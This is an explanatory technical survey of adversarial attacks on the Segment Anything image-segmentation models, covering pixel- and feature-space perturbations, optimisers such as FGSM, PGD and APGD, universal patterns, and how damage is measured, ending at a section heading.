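# Feature-space adversarial attacks on image segmentation foundation models

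## How promptable segmentation works and where it can be attacked

Image segmentation is the task of deciding which pixels of a picture belong to which object. With a promptable segmentation model, a user clicks on an object, draws a box round it or types its name, and the model returns a mask that marks each pixel as inside or outside the object. The best-known example is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, trained it on more than 1 billion masks from 11 million photographs, and it works on many kinds of image that were not in its training data. Meta followed it with SAM 2, which adds a memory for tracking objects through video, and SAM 3, which accepts short noun phrases and scores whether the named thing is present. Meta also offers an updated version, SAM 3.1.

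Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make image segmentation models return useless masks. SAM first converts the picture into numerical features, then uses those features to produce every mask. An attacker who corrupts the features, in what is called a feature-space adversarial attack, can therefore spoil many masks at once. Whether this does more harm than attacking individual masks depends largely on how the model's parts interact.

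### From image to mask

SAM consists of an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. The supplement to *Segment Anything* (2023) gives the dimensions. SAM rescales the image and pads its shorter side to make it 1,024×1,024 pixels. The image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors through attention, which gives each vector a weighted mix of information from others. Each patch is 16×16 pixels, so there are 64×64 patches. In ViT-H, the largest version of the encoder, most layers apply attention only within 14×14 windows of patches, while four evenly spaced layers apply it across all patches. Two small convolutions then reduce each vector to 256 numbers. The resulting 64×64 grid of vectors is the image embedding.

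The grid keeps the layout of the image. The vector in row 10, column 20 corresponds to the block of pixels at that position, and the decoder treats it as information about that block. Attention also mixes in information from other parts of the image, so changing the pixels in one corner can alter vectors across the whole grid.

The prompt encoder turns a click into a 256-number vector by adding two vectors, one that encodes the coordinates and one that marks the click as foreground or background. A box becomes a pair of vectors for its top-left and bottom-right corners. Text passes through the text encoder of CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with words. If the prompt is a rough mask, SAM shrinks it to the size of the grid and adds it to the embedding position by position.

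The mask decoder combines the prompt with the embedding. It first appends a few learned output vectors to the prompt vectors. In each of its two layers, these vectors exchange information with one another, collect information from the embedding grid, pass through a small network and then feed information back into the grid. The decoder then enlarges the grid to 256×256 positions with 32 numbers each, and turns each output vector into 32 weights. A position's score is the sum of its 32 numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. The position belongs to the mask if its score is positive, so an attacker can add or remove it by shifting the features far enough to change the score's sign.

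A single click can be ambiguous, since a user who clicks on a shirt may want to segment the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM therefore returns three candidate masks for one click, each with an estimate of its quality.

The encoder never receives the prompt, so SAM can compute the embedding once, store it, and run only the prompt encoder and decoder for each new click. The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation, and Mintun and colleagues report about 50 milliseconds per prompt in a web browser. To have SAM label its own training images, Meta placed a 32×32 grid of points over each full image. SAM then drew masks for all 1,024 prompts from one embedding, so a fault in that embedding affects every prompt.

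The prompt affects features only inside the decoder. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) reports that different types of prompt can produce decoder features with similarities as low as 0.6 to 0.7 for the same footage.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input computed to make the model fail. The attacker usually wants the change to be too small for a person to notice, and the perturbation budget, ε, limits its size. Most work on segmentation measures the change by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows the red, green and blue values of every pixel to each move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) adopts this figure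 as general practice. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (Croce and Hein, 2023) uses budgets as small as 1/255, a single step.

The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it restricts the total change but lets the attacker concentrate that change in a few pixels. A colour image of 1,024×1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 56. Within the same limit, an attacker could instead turn about a thousand pixels from black to white, which anyone would see.

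Changes of a few steps per pixel can matter because their effects add up, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For one unit that reads all 3.1 million values with equally large weights, the chosen perturbation moves the sum about 1,800 times as far as random noise typically would. This is only a rough guide to scale, because a deep network is far from being one weighted sum, but SAM does tolerate ordinary distortions. In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026),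 ten moderate distortions of abdominal CT scans, including blurring and downsampling, each changed SAM's average Dice score, a measure of overlap between masks, by less than 0.01.

The attacker normally needs gradients to find the damaging direction, because they measure how each pixel affects the model's output. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute these gradients. This is a realistic assumption for SAM because Meta published its weights under a permissive licence. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) makes the same assumption for SAM 3.

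In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another without using the second model's weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbed image often causes errors in networks with different designs, and Goodfellow and colleagues tried to explain why. The attack tends to be weaker on the second model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, to withstand attacks. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

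*Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "cross-prompt transfer" when only the click changes and the model stays the same. "Cross-prompt attack" is a clearer name, and it leaves "transfer" for a change of model.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, needs one step. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a model with weights θ does badly on image x with correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget:

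x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm and multiplies the result by ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2".

A single step is the best choice only if the loss rises in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

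xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image onto the nearest point within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. By default, Zhang and colleagues use ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. A pixel value that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection holds it there while other values keep changing.

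Papers differ on whether PGD includes a random starting point. *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024) uses the name only for the version with one, and calls repeated FGSM without one the basic iterative method (BIM). Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this to suggest that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better. Their evidence comes from small classifiers of digits and photographs, whereas every step of an attack on SAM requires a pass through a very large encoder. Croce and Hein use 100 steps of a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, and consider this few in a field where thousands are common. A ten-step attack on SAM that does little may therefore have stopped too early.

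### Three kinds of attack

Write φ for the image encoder, P for the prompt, and g for everything that happens after the encoder, so that SAM's mask is g(φ(x), P). A mask-targeted pixel attack looks for a small change δ to the pixels that spoils the mask for a given prompt:

maximise L(g(φ(x + δ), P), g(φ(x), P)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula L measures the difference between the attacked mask and the clean one. A feature-targeted pixel attack also changes the pixels, but its objective stops at the encoder. Croce and Hein use the squared distance between the two embeddings:

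maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A feature-space attack on the image encoder uses neither the decoder nor the prompt, so the attacker does not have to guess where a user will click. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same idea to image encoders in general, where the attacker may not know what task the rest of the system performs.

A direct feature perturbation leaves the pixels alone and adds a change η to the features inside the model:

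maximise L(g(φ(x) + η, P), g(φ(x), P)), with ‖η‖ ≤ ε′

Mask-targeted pixel attacks, feature-targeted pixel attacks and direct feature perturbations are closely related. *Off the Rails* (2026), a paper on attacking the planning software of self-driving cars, writes the most harmful small pixel change as ε · sign(Jᵀv). J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel, and v is the direction in which the attacker wants to push the features. Each step of both pixel attacks has this form, with a different v. For a mask-targeted attack, v comes from the decoder and is the direction that most damages the mask for that prompt. For a feature-targeted attack, v is the displacement of the embedding so far, because moving further in that direction increases its distance from the original embedding. With a direct feature perturbation, the attacker can skip J and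 move the features along v.

A mask-targeted attack uses its whole budget on feature changes that affect the decoder's output, but only for the prompts included in the calculation, so masks for other prompts may remain intact. A feature-targeted attack disturbs the features used for every prompt, but may waste part of its budget on changes that don't affect any mask. The case for attacking features is therefore uncertain, since distance between embeddings is a proxy for damage to the masks and only experiments can show how good a proxy it is.

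The formula also shows that the gradient is zero before the first step, because the displacement is zero and so v is zero. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which attacks the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures, gives an FGSM recipe that starts from this point and uses squared embedding distance as its example loss. Following the recipe exactly would leave the picture unchanged. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids this.

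Perturbing features directly requires writing into the model's memory while it runs, which someone who uploads a doctored photograph cannot do. There may also be no small pixel change that produces a given η. *Off the Rails* argues that encoders amplify small input changes, so a pixel budget of 8/255 can cause feature changes orders of magnitude larger than the pixel change. This argument rests on a general property of deep networks and compares numbers on two different scales. It does not show that pixel changes can move the features in every direction that would degrade the decoder's output.

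The scales also make perturbation budgets harder to set. Features have no fixed range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 has no natural meaning for them. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which perturbs the features of a text classifier, sets the limit at 25% of their average absolute value.

Direct perturbation has uses outside attack. To train a mask-correcting model on realistic faulty masks, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learning from Adversity*, gave SAM's decoder extra vectors alongside the prompt vectors and applied FGSM to those extra vectors, leaving the pixels and image embedding unchanged.

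Papers use "feature-space" both for attacks that perturb pixels to change a model's features and for attacks that perturb the features directly. *FSPGD* (2025) labels its method an "intermediate-feature space attack", and Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, describe launching their attack "from feature space", but both methods change only the pixels. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) contrasts pixel-space attacks with feature-space attacks, which it describes as operating on intermediate representations. By that description, the attack by Lu and colleagues would hardly count as a feature-space attack.

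"Input-level" is equally ambiguous, because it can refer to where the attacker makes the change or to what the change targets. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes an attack at the input, feature and output levels. The attack changes only the pixels, by adding the same fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every image. In that paper, "input level" refers to using real noun phrases as prompts while computing the pattern.

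### Measuring the damage

Most results use two scores. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that two masks share, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels, divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. If a predicted mask has 80 pixels, the true mask has 100, and they share 60, then together they cover 80 + 100 − 60 = 120 pixels. The IoU is 60/120 = 0.50, and the Dice score is (2 × 60)/(80 + 100) ≈ 0.67.

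For any pair of masks, Dice equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice is higher than IoU except when both are 0 or 1. A drop of 0.1 in Dice therefore doesn't mean the same damage as a drop of 0.1 in IoU. Dice can also be part of an attack's objective. Wang and colleagues compute it on soft masks, which hold a probability for each pixel instead of a yes or no, because probabilities give attackers a gradient they can use.

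Most studies of SAM report mean IoU (mIoU), the average over all masks and prompts tested, where a lower value means a stronger attack. This average can hide a split between masks the attack leaves intact and masks it destroys, so Lu and colleagues also report the share of masks whose IoU falls below 50% and below 10%.

The vulnerability score depends on the mask used for comparison as much as on the formula. Zhang and colleagues compare the attacked mask with the one SAM drew on the clean image, so their score is 1.0 when there is no attack and measures how far an attack changes the model's behaviour. Croce and Hein compare it with annotated masks from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, to measure how well SAM still finds the object. On that measure, SAM scores 59.86% before any attack. Much of the shortfall may come from the ambiguity of a single click. In Meta's tests on pictures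 of people, reported in the *Segment Anything* supplement, mIoU was about 55% with one click and about 90% with three.

The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about an attack. For example, an attack could replace the earlier 80-pixel prediction with another 80-pixel mask that also has 60 pixels inside the true object but shares only 20 pixels with the first prediction. The IoU with the true mask would still be 0.50, so the attack would appear to have had no effect, but the IoU with the clean prediction would be 20/140, or 0.14, which would suggest that it almost completely succeeded. Some papers use both standards. Lu and colleagues, for example, define their goal as a low IoU with the clean prediction but report IoU with annotated masks.

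SAM returns three masks for a single click, so an evaluation must also choose which one to score. Croce and Hein score the mask with the highest estimated quality. That estimate depends on the same embedding as the masks, so an attack can lower the measured score by making a poor mask rank first, even if one of the other two still fits the object.

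## Attack-SAM and other pixel attacks aimed at the predicted mask

The most direct way to attack SAM is to choose a prompt and adjust the image's pixels until the mask SAM predicts for that prompt disappears. These attacks can erase the mask almost completely with changes that are hard to see. They are less reliable when the user clicks somewhere the attacker did not plan for, and several later attacks try to fix this while still targeting the predicted mask. These early results are for the first SAM, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports that attacks designed for it fail on SAM 2.

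### Removing a single mask

An attacker usually tries to make an image classifier return the wrong label. SAM's masks have no labels, so in Attack-SAM Zhang and colleagues aim for an empty mask instead. To get one, the attacker has to push the scores across the whole object below zero. Write s(x, P) for the map of scores that SAM computes from image x and prompt P. The attack solves

minimise ‖max(s(x + δ, P), −10) + 10‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

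A score of 5 adds 15² = 225 to this loss, a score of 0 adds 100, and a score of −10 or lower adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues chose −10 because background scores are often around that value. They call the loss ClipMSE because it is a mean squared error that ignores scores below the threshold. An ordinary squared error would penalise a score of −14 for being too low, and the attacker would waste part of the budget raising it back to −10.

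With one click as the prompt and a budget of 8/255, a single FGSM step lowered mIoU from 1.0 to 0.48, and ten PGD steps lowered it to 0.049. With ordinary squared error instead of the clipped version, PGD lowered it only to 0.16. The choice of loss made almost no difference to FGSM, because one step rarely pushes a score below −10, where clipping takes effect.

The same approach can add masks. Zhang and colleagues replaced −10 with a positive threshold and made SAM mark an entire picture as one object. With other targets, SAM responded to a click on a dog with a mask shaped like a circle, a square or a cow from another photograph. They show these as examples but give no success rates. Some of the new masks still contain fragments of the old one.

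*Robustness of SAM* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same −10 threshold and varied the perturbation budget from 0.1/255 to 8/255. With 20 PGD steps against ViT-H, mIoU for clicks was 0.51 at 0.3/255, 0.17 at 1/255 and 0.03 at 3/255. Ordinary image files store pixel values in increments of 1/255, so rounding would erase the smallest of these perturbations, but a perturbation of 1/255 survives saving and destroys most of the mask. FGSM gained little from a larger budget, with an mIoU of 0.52 at 1/255 and 0.46 at 8/255.

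A larger encoder gave no clear protection. At 1/255, PGD left an mIoU of 0.15 on ViT-B, 0.09 on ViT-L and 0.17 on ViT-H. Boxes were easier to attack than clicks when the attacker knew the box in advance, with an mIoU of 0.04 on ViT-H at 1/255.

### Why the noise depends on the prompt

In all of these experiments, the attacker knows the prompt. To test what happens otherwise, Zhang and colleagues computed the noise for one click, the source prompt, and then clicked elsewhere. The mIoU at the new click was 0.42. It fell to 0.12 when they computed the noise from 100 source clicks together, and to 0.097 with 400. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the user's exact click, but using 400 source clicks instead of 100 lowered the mIoU by less than 0.03.

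Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM draws its mask around the click, so noise computed for that click mainly disrupts the surrounding area. The gradient, Jᵀv, shows more precisely how the noise depends on the click. The encoder's Jacobian J is the same for every prompt, but the attacker computes the direction v by backpropagating through the decoder as it processes one prompt, so v depends on that prompt in two ways.

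One limitation is that only positions with scores above −10 contribute to ClipMSE. After a click on a dog, these are mostly the dog's own positions, so the gradient contains little information about how to hide the cat beside it.

The other is the set of 32 weights with which the decoder scores each position. If w is the weight vector for the first click, and the attack shifts the 32 features at some position by −c·w, where c is a small positive number, the score for that click falls by c‖w‖². For a second click with weights w′, the score at the same position changes by −c(w·w′). If the two weight vectors are perpendicular, the second score does not change, and if w·w′ is negative, it rises. This example simplifies the decoder, since the prompt also alters the 32 features, but it shows how noise can overfit to one prompt even when two clicks concern the same part of the picture.

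Averaging the loss over many clicks replaces v with the average of many such vectors. This average keeps the components that the vectors share and partly cancels those that differ.

Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) measured the overfitting in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*. Their attack aims to make SAM return the mask it would produce for a different target image, so a higher mIoU here means a stronger attack. They used 100 images from SA-1B, Meta's training dataset for SAM, with a budget of 8/255, and tested each perturbation at 64 random positions. With 100 training clicks, mIoU was 57.57% on those clicks and 47.03% on the test clicks. Adding training clicks raised mIoU on the test clicks but lowered it on the training clicks. They attribute the drop to conflicts between prompts during optimisation.

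They then removed the decoder from the calculation and pushed the image's embedding towards that of the target image. This reached 75.71%, well above what the mask-targeted version achieved even on the clicks it had trained on. The result suggests that attacking features works better, but perhaps only for this goal. Different clicks on the target image should produce different masks, so the attack has to change the same features in conflicting ways. When the goal is to remove masks, the attack has to lower the scores for every prompt, so there is probably less conflict. That would fit the low mIoU that Zhang and colleagues reached with 400 clicks.

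Attacks are less likely to survive a change in prompt type than a change in where the user clicks. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the IoU with the clean mask below 0.5 for both a click and a box. On SA-1B, with 20 steps and a large budget of 16/255, noise computed for a click succeeded on 3.3% of images and noise computed for a box on 44.5%. The problem persists in SAM 3, where the universal pattern by Wang and colleagues left an average precision of 46.00 when trained with one prompt, compared with 18.73 for their full method.

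### Covering a region

An attacker who wants to hide one object does not need to defeat every possible click, only those that land on or near it. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, draw a rectangle around the object and place an evenly spaced grid of m × n clicks inside it. Their sampling-based region attack (S-RA) uses PGD to minimise the average ClipMSE loss over the grid:

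L_S-RA = (1/mn) Σₚ L(x + δ, p)

The extra clicks add fairly little computation. Each needs its own pass through the small decoder, but the attacker can sum their gradients at the embedding and backpropagate through the encoder once.

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on 200 SA-1B images, using rectangles one third the width and height of the image. They computed the noise on ViT-B, the smallest SAM encoder, and clicked on a random point in the rectangle. For comparison, they ran Attack-SAM against the rectangle's centre and tested it in the same way. They also tested the noise on ViT-H, which has about seven times as many parameters. The results below are mIoU with the clean mask, in per cent.

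| Attack, computed on ViT-B | Tested on | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, centre click | ViT-B | 20.56 | 10.48 | 4.28 | 3.69 |
| S-RA | ViT-B | 2.99 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| Attack-SAM, centre click | ViT-H | 59.58 | 48.49 | 43.95 | 32.47 |
| S-RA | ViT-H | 46.32 | 43.32 | 40.75 | 31.64 |
| T-RA | ViT-H | 45.01 | 17.70 | 9.34 | 11.43 |

On ViT-B, S-RA helps most when the budget is small. At 8/255, even the noise made for the centre click leaves only 4.28%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found 42% for a different click in their own test. Nearby clicks often fall on the same object and produce much the same mask, so overfitting matters less within a region than across a whole picture. The narrower goal also limits the damage. In Shen and colleagues' example, a corgi inside the rectangle disappears while SAM continues to segment everything outside it.

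S-RA avoids overfitting to the click but still overfits to the encoder, and its advantage over Attack-SAM nearly vanishes on ViT-H. The transferable version, T-RA, counters this by varying the image during optimisation. At each step it makes several copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, and randomly rescales their frequency components, by up to 10% either way in the best setting. It then averages the update over the copies. This is meant to find adversarial noise that does not depend on the particular frequencies ViT-B uses.

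A denser grid of clicks strengthened T-RA. At 8/255, reducing the spacing from 80 to 50 pixels lowered mIoU from 12.69% to 8.97%. T-RA transferred unevenly to other versions of SAM. With the same budget, mIoU was 7.75% on the smallest EfficientSAM but 57.01% on MobileSAM, both lighter models built for speed. Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few hand-picked images to Meta's online SAM demonstration. Some attacks worked, but not at every point in the target region, and the test was too small to give a success rate.

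### One pattern for every picture

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. In 2024, Zhou, Song and colleagues, in *DarkSAM*, tried to find a universal perturbation that would spoil SAM's masks on any image and for any prompt. They call the method prompt-free because the attacker does not need to know the user's prompt. However, computing the perturbation still involves prompts and the mask decoder, so DarkSAM is a mask-targeted attack.

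For each training image, Zhou and colleagues draw ten random prompts and merge the resulting masks into a rough map of the foreground. The spatial part of the attack then tries to invert this map by pushing scores in the foreground towards −1 and those in the background towards +1, so that SAM misses the real objects and marks background as objects.

The frequency part separates the coarse outlines of an image from its fine texture, using a wavelet transform. If low(·) and high(·) stand for the two components, its loss is

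‖low(x + δ) − low(x)‖² − μ‖high(x + δ) − high(x)‖²

up to a constant, with μ = 0.01. Minimising it keeps the outlines similar and makes the texture different. Zhou and colleagues included this part because earlier work found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. Both filters are linear, however, so the image cancels out and the loss reduces to ‖low(δ)‖² − μ‖high(δ)‖². It contains no information about SAM. Its role is to steer the pattern towards fine detail, while the spatial part supplies the information about what damages the masks. Zhou and colleagues report that leaving out any component made the attack weaker.

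They computed each pattern from 100 images with a budget of 10/255, tested it on 2,000 images, and compared the predicted masks with annotated ones. On SA-1B, a pattern computed from SA-1B images reduced SAM's mIoU from 77.21% to 0.14% with click prompts and from 89.41% to 5.19% with box prompts. The attack was about as strong on HQ-SAM and PerSAM, two SAM variants with the same ViT-B encoder, where mIoU fell to about 1% or less with both prompt types.

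The attack's strength depends on the images used to compute the pattern. A pattern computed from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, reduced SAM's score to 22.11% for click prompts on SA-1B. With box prompts, SAM also scored higher under attack when the test images came from a different dataset than the pattern. The SA-1B pattern reduced its score on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, from 79.00% to 27.38%.

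Changing the prompt type also weakened DarkSAM, though much less than it weakened the attacks Long and colleagues tested. Averaged over patterns from four image collections, noise computed with boxes cut the mIoU for clicks on SA-1B by 65.93 percentage points, while noise computed with clicks cut the mIoU for boxes by 44.13 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that boxes work better for the attacker because they give more complete information about an object. Long and colleagues' results also favored boxes.

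More prompts did not always make an attack stronger. DarkSAM became stronger as the number of prompts per image rose from one to ten, then weaker as it rose towards 100, but Attack-SAM worked better with 400 source clicks than with 100. The two attacks use their prompts differently. DarkSAM merges the masks from its prompts into a single target, and Zhou and colleagues think too many random clicks fill this target with redundant areas.

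Zhou and colleagues also adapted Attack-SAM to produce a universal pattern. With click prompts on SA-1B, the pattern lowered mIoU by only 9.54 points, compared with 77.07 for DarkSAM. This is a hard test for Attack-SAM, which Zhang and colleagues designed to attack one image at a time. Zhou and colleagues did not include Croce and Hein's embedding attack in the comparison, so their results do not show whether a universal attack should target masks or features.

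An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed needs to change only a small part of the image. Qiao and colleagues trained a visible patch on 500 SA-1B images, with no limit on its pixel values, and tested it on 100 others. A patch covering 0.5% of the image, or about 72×72 pixels in a 1,024×1,024 image, reduced mIoU to 0.05 with click prompts and 0.21 with box prompts. These figures average the best result from each of three training runs, so they may overstate what a typical patch achieves.

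### Fewer pixels, added noise and attacks without gradients

In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) examined whether ordinary disturbances undo attacks on SAM. They also examined attacks that change few pixels or do not use SAM's gradients. They selected 100 SA-1B photographs that each show one person. A separate detector, Grounding DINO, turned the word "person" into a box, and SAM drew a mask from the box. They kept the box fixed during the attack and tried to invert the mask.

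Their modified FGSM takes repeated steps of 1/255 towards the inverted mask. It reduced IoU to 1.4% on average, with a largest change of about 12/255. Their own method, the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), changes only the pixels with the largest gradients, 2,653 of them per step in the best setting. It reduced IoU to 1.7%, with a mean squared change of 7 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 13 for the modified FGSM. Concentrating the change moved some values by 254, almost the full range, so FIGA would violate any of the ℓ∞ budgets above.

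FIGA was also more fragile than the modified FGSM. When Jankowski and colleagues replaced "person" with "human" or "man", IoU rose to 19.0% under FIGA but stayed at 5.7% or below under the modified FGSM. SAM receives only the detector's boxes, not the words, so this tests sensitivity to small changes in the box more than understanding of language.

Jankowski and colleagues then added random Gaussian noise to the attacked images, expecting it to disturb the computed changes and restore the masks. The noise quickly restored the masks attacked with FIGA. The modified FGSM still worked on average when the noise had a standard deviation of 3.6, as large as the attack's own root-mean-square change, and only much stronger noise restored the masks. This is possibly because random noise mostly cancels out, as in the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues.

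The attacks that had no access to SAM's gradients failed. SIMBA tries random changes, observes the output and keeps those that help. Its changes were far larger than those of the white-box attacks, but the predicted mask still had 67.0% IoU with the original. EBAD, a transfer attack, uses PGD to fool several other segmentation models at once and then applies the result to SAM. After this attack, IoU was still about 96% for "person" and 93% to 94% for the other two words.

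Jankowski and colleagues attribute EBAD's failure to the substitute models, which were much smaller than SAM and unlike it. One used a network with 44.5 million parameters, compared with SAM's 636 million. There may also be a measurement error. The reported mean squared change for EBAD is 29,549, or a typical shift of about 172 out of 255 in every pixel value. That would make most photographs unrecognisable, and it is hard to see how SAM could still return almost the same mask. The result is therefore weak evidence that SAM resists transfer attacks in general. The T-RA result is further reason for doubt, since that attack used SAM's smallest encoder as the substitute and left an mIoU of only 9.34% on the largest.

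## Segment (Almost) Nothing: pixel noise that displaces the whole embedding

The mask-targeted attacks in the previous section all use prompts in their calculations, even those meant to work for any prompt. In 2023, Croce and Hein used neither prompts nor the mask decoder. They compute small pixel changes that move SAM's image embedding as far as possible from its original value, expecting a badly distorted embedding to give poor masks whatever the user clicks or draws. Zheng and colleagues had attacked the encoder alone a month earlier, but they pulled the embedding towards that of another image, whereas Croce and Hein's attack is untargeted.

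### An objective without a prompt

A mask-targeted attack compares g(φ(x + δ), P) with g(φ(x), P), where φ is the encoder, P is the prompt and g is the rest of the model. Croce and Hein's attack instead maximises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂², the squared distance between the encoder's outputs, which depends on neither P nor g. One run per image therefore produces a single perturbed image that can be used against every prompt.

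Displacement is only a proxy for damage, however. Suppose that moving the embedding by one unit can change SAM's map of mask scores, s(x, P), by at most K_P. Then

‖s(x + δ, P) − s(x, P)‖ ≤ K_P · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

If the embedding barely moves, the scores barely move either, for any prompt. A large displacement only raises the limit on the damage.

The squared distance is a sum over all 64×64 positions and all 256 numbers at each, about a million terms, so a vector that describes empty sky counts as much as one that describes the object a user wants. The encoder also limits how much each position can contribute. According to *Segment Anything*, SAM's encoder ends with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's entries to have mean 0 and variance 1 before applying learned scaling factors. Without those factors, every 256-number vector would have length √256 = 16, and the squared distance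 between two of them could not exceed 32² = 1,024. The attacker therefore has to turn vectors away from their original directions, since it can't lengthen them. Once a vector points nearly the opposite way, further gains have to come from other positions, which probably helps to spread the damage across the picture.

### How the optimiser works

For noise made for a single image, Croce and Hein use 100 steps of Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed so that nobody has to tune the step size. If f is the squared embedding distance and η the current step size, each step first computes an ordinary PGD update and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

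zᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + η · sign(∇f(xᵗ)))

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75(zᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹))

The step size starts at 2ε, enough for z to jump from one end of the allowed range to the other. This lets the attack explore widely before it settles on one perturbation. At fixed checkpoints, APGD either halves the step or keeps it. For a 100-step run, the published formula gives checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which get closer together as the run goes on.

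APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint increased f. It also does so if it didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint and the best value of f hasn't improved since then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image found so far.

In the 2020 experiments, PGD with a fixed step size tended to stop improving early, so a long run did not guarantee a strong attack. With the usual classification loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Croce and Hein do not report this comparison for SAM's embedding distance, but APGD is probably a stronger optimiser than the 10 or 20 fixed-size steps they list for earlier attacks on SAM.

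### The test on ADE20K

The main numerical evidence comes from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. For each class in a validation image, Croce and Hein took the largest connected region and discarded it if it covered fewer than 900 pixels, about 0.3% of a 512×512 image. They placed one click at the region's farthest point from its border, as Meta does in its tests. This gave 589 pairs of mask and click from 100 images, so each perturbed image was tested with about six clicks on average, none of which was used to compute the noise.

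"Segment (Almost) Nothing" attacks the ViT-H version of SAM and compares the model's highest-rated mask with the annotation. It also tests universal noise. The results are mIoU percentages.

| Budget | Image-specific noise | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 59.86 | 59.86 |
| 1/255 | 16.71 | 58.98 |
| 2/255 | 11.63 | 45.09 |
| 4/255 | 9.42 | 20.08 |
| 8/255 | 7.33 | 11.24 |

Image-specific noise that changes each colour value by at most one step removes 43 points, or 72% of SAM's clean score. Raising the limit to eight steps removes only another nine points. Even a useless mask can overlap the right one. For example, a mask that covers the whole picture has an IoU of 0.10 with an object that fills a tenth of it. The remaining score therefore does not show that SAM still finds some objects properly.

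To compute the universal noise, Croce and Hein maximise the total displacement over a set of training images that share one perturbation:

maximise Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xᵢ)‖₂²

Croce and Hein used 100 ADE20K images that were not in the test set. Each iteration draws ten at random and divides each image's gradient by its ℓ2 norm, so that no single image dominates the sum. Because the batch changes every time, so does the objective, and a lower value could come from either a bad step or a harder batch. APGD has no way to separate the two, so they used ordinary PGD, with 100 iterations for this test.

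At 1/255 the universal pattern has almost no effect. At 8/255 it does about as much damage as image-specific noise at 2/255, so at that level a shared pattern must be roughly four times as strong to do the same damage. The encoder's Jacobian, which determines how pixel changes move the features, differs from image to image. A shared pattern can therefore use only directions that work on many images at once, and these are apparently too weak when the noise is very small. Croce and Hein expect more training images, more iterations or larger batches to help, but they did not test this.

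### Damage seen only in pictures

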